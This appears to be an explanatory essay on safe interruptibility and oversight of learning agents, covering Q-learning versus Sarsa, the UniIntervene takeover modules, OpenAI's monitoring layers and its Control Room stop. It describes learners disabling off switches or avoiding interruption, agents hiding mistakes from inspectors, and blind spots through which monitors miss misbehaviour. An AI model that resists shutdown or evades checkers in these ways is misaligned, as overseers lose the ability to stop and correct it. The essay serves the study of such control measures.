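Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for a way to interrupt a learner without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go outside, carrying boxes earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, which the people who shut it down didn't intend to teach it.

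Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it still learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy:

policy in use = θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × learner's policy

The value I, between 0 and 1, represents whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a stop button. θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect.

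Whether the learner ignores interruptions depends on how it updates its values. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the value of an action towards different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation

Sarsa: reward + γ × Q of the action that actually comes next

If someone interrupts the agent at the next step, Sarsa updates using the value of the action the interruption imposes, so it lowers its estimate of whatever led there. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, even if the interruption prevented the agent from taking it. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's problems, a route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. An alternative that is never interrupted is worth 1.8. Q-learning learns to prefer the first route, while Sarsa learns to prefer the alternative.

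Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. HIL-SERL already updates this way, using the action its learner would take next. But the proof covers only learners that store a separate value for every action in every situation, so it doesn't extend to HIL-SERL's neural networks.

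Leike and colleagues found the same difference in neural-network learners. In their grid, a corridor had a 50% chance of halting the learner for the rest of the episode, and pressing a button off the direct path disabled the halt. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the policy it is following, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers had it learn from the action carried out rather than the one it had proposed.

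Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied more algorithms and concluded that developers can prevent learners from avoiding interruptions by choosing the right algorithm. Some differences between algorithms are subtle. For example, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), one version of Sarsa ignores how an override affects its current action but still tries to disable the off switch because of how an override affects its later actions.

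Safe interruptibility has important limits:

- It assumes that the reward is correct. A robot with the wrong goal will go back to pursuing it after every interruption, so someone has to keep watching.
- The learner must be able to try every action in every situation again and again, which is impossible if some of them destroy the robot.
- To leave room for this exploration, θ starts below 1 and rises slowly. Under one schedule, 1 − 1/log t, an interruption would still have about a 7% chance of not taking effect at a given step after a million steps. A different constant would lower that figure but slow down exploration. An emergency stop can't work this way.
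- Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can have this property, particularly those that search directly for a good policy. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, which an agent should prepare for.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later extended the idea to several agents learning together. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies it to drones whose supervisors temporarily take control.

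Making a learner ignore interruptions also conflicts with teaching, because the learner then can't learn from their timing. RLIF works because its learner tries to avoid interruptions. Developers could use one control for corrections that feed into training and another for stops that carry no penalty. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the stopped episodes can introduce a bias of its own. If people always stop a robot that is about to fall off a ledge, the remaining records will show only the visits to the ledge that ended well.

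### Helping the supervisor judge

Checking outcomes can remove the advantage of hidden mistakes. Suppose an inspector later examines the parts that the robot inserted, finds the same share q of the mistakes from either method, and deducts another point for each one found. The average penalty is then 0.04 + 0.05q for the method in plain view and 0.02 + 0.10q for the hidden one. Training favours the method in plain view once the inspector finds more than 40% of mistakes. Inspecting only a random tenth of the parts would also be enough if the inspector caught every mistake in them and deducted more than 4 points for each.

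So the inspection can be slow and incomplete, provided that it finds hidden mistakes about as often as visible ones. But the outcome alone is little evidence of how the robot achieved it. The robot may have put a part in the right place but knocked a tray off the table on the way.

A reviewer with a recording can notice the fallen tray, and can replay the video slowly or ask a colleague. By then it is too late to rescue the episode or undo permanent damage, but the reviewer can still stop the robot from repeating the mistake.

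AI-assisted critique speeds up this review by having a second program point out possible faults, which a person then confirms or rejects. This helps when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. If a robot does something unacceptable for two seconds in an hour of work, a person watching the whole hour may well miss it. A program that picks out ten suspicious moments leaves less than a minute to watch, but this only helps if the unacceptable moment is among them. The person must also judge that moment correctly, which the remote worker in the Austin school bus case failed to do despite being asked the right question.

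OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to watch its own models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, human response. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the automated investigator can page staff, and the monitoring uses computing equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it watches. Staff then spend their time on cases the automated layers have selected, so they may never see a problem that the early layers miss.

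### A machine that takes over

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, go further and let a program take over as well. Their module watches a robot arm that is learning by HIL-SERL and estimates from camera images how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. It then predicts a risk score based on the last eight steps:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − progress made i steps ago)

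V is the current estimate, and i runs from 0 to 7. In the paper, the module takes over when the predicted score reaches zero, which means recent progress has averaged no more than 0.005 per step. At that pace, the whole task would take at least 200 steps. The module then looks up a similar difficulty in its records, finds a better position that the robot reached later in the same episode, and steers towards it. A person can still take over if the situation is unsafe or unfamiliar.

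The people Teegavarapu and colleagues studied timed their takeovers similarly, so the module automates part of what human supervisors do.

In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), much the same team tested the module again alongside a successor. The successor learns during training whether to leave the learner in control, steer it back to a demonstrated path, or hand control to a program that follows a plan for the task. The two tests used five tasks each and had three in common.

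| Test | Method | Success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| October 2026 | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene greatly reduced human work in both tests, but its improvement in success is less certain. Deng and colleagues report an 8.6% improvement, but that figure is relative and amounts to seven more successes in 100 attempts. In the later test, which used 300 attempts per method, UniIntervene only tied with HIL-SERL.

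Takeovers were common during training with UniIntervene++. Human or automated control accounted for 56% of steps, and nearly all of that was automated. In a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

These modules replace people much more in rescuing a robot that is failing at its task than in stopping one that is behaving unacceptably. To train UniIntervene's measure of progress, the researchers gave successful episodes values that rose steadily from 0 to 1 and failed ones a value of 0 throughout. A program then scanned the resulting estimates for declines, plateaus and sudden drops to decide when a takeover was due. Nobody labelled behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. A robot that scratched a motherboard while inserting a memory card would appear to be making good progress, so the module would probably let it continue.

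Both teams kept a human override. Deng and colleagues say people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. In UniIntervene++, the module can't control whether the person may step in, because human takeover isn't one of the options it selects from.

### Who checks the module?

With UniIntervene++, people were in control for fewer than 8 steps in every 1,000, mostly early in training. The person who used to do the module's job is the obvious choice to watch for the remaining cases, but they would have to stay alert while almost nothing happens, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

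A second program could check the one that takes over, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. UniIntervene uses the same measure of progress to decide when to take over and to choose which positions to aim for. If that measure gives a bad position a high score, the module may steer the robot there without detecting a problem. A checker trained on the same data might make the same mistake.

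Developers can also test a monitor on known failures. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. This is useful evidence about familiar failures but weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI also lists simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses.

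Random audits directly estimate how often a monitor misses problems. Suppose people carefully review 300 random episodes that the monitor passed and find no problems. If 1% of such episodes were bad, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. The audit is therefore good evidence that the monitor misses problems in less than 1% of the episodes it passes, but it can't rule out a rare disaster. It also works only if the reviewers can recognise a problem when they have enough time.

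Training an agent to avoid a checker's objections brings back the incentive to avoid notice, no matter who the checker is. A better monitor makes hiding mistakes less rewarding, but mistakes in its blind spots still go unpenalized. OpenAI lists how to monitor agents without encouraging them to conceal or evade as a separate concern. One precaution is to keep some checks out of training, so that the agent never learns to satisfy them.

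### Keeping a human stop

Companies have started to build in ways to stop their AI systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI says it must be able to detect problems and stop models quickly because the risks grow as models become more powerful. The stop is one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes isolated environments during research and close monitoring when staff use the models.

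According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, each job needs permission whenever it requests more output from a model, and Control Room stops a job by withdrawing that permission. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until it is working again, so a failure delays jobs rather than letting them run without control.

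Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, requires models to put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. They must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. This ranking addresses the incentive in the warehouse example, where the robot lost its reward when it was interrupted. But the draft is a statement of intent, and Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

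One objection to relying on people is that they are too slow. The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to intervene. A robot that acts ten times a second, like the one that inserted memory cards, would take 350 actions in that time. OpenAI's system partly allows for this, since its monitors can pause a job without waiting for a person when the risk is high enough.

People may also know too little to make the right decision, as Bainbridge argued and the off-switch game illustrates. This is a strong objection to letting a weaker supervisor overrule an agent's methods. It has less force when the dispute is about aims, because the agent's skill doesn't determine what people should want. But it applies again when an acceptable aim has effects that the supervisor can't follow.

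Both objections matter less if a machine can stop the agent immediately and a person decides whether the agent may restart. The person then has time to look at the evidence and ask for help. However, needless stops leave the agent idle, and someone must still stop the agent when the machine fails to detect a problem.
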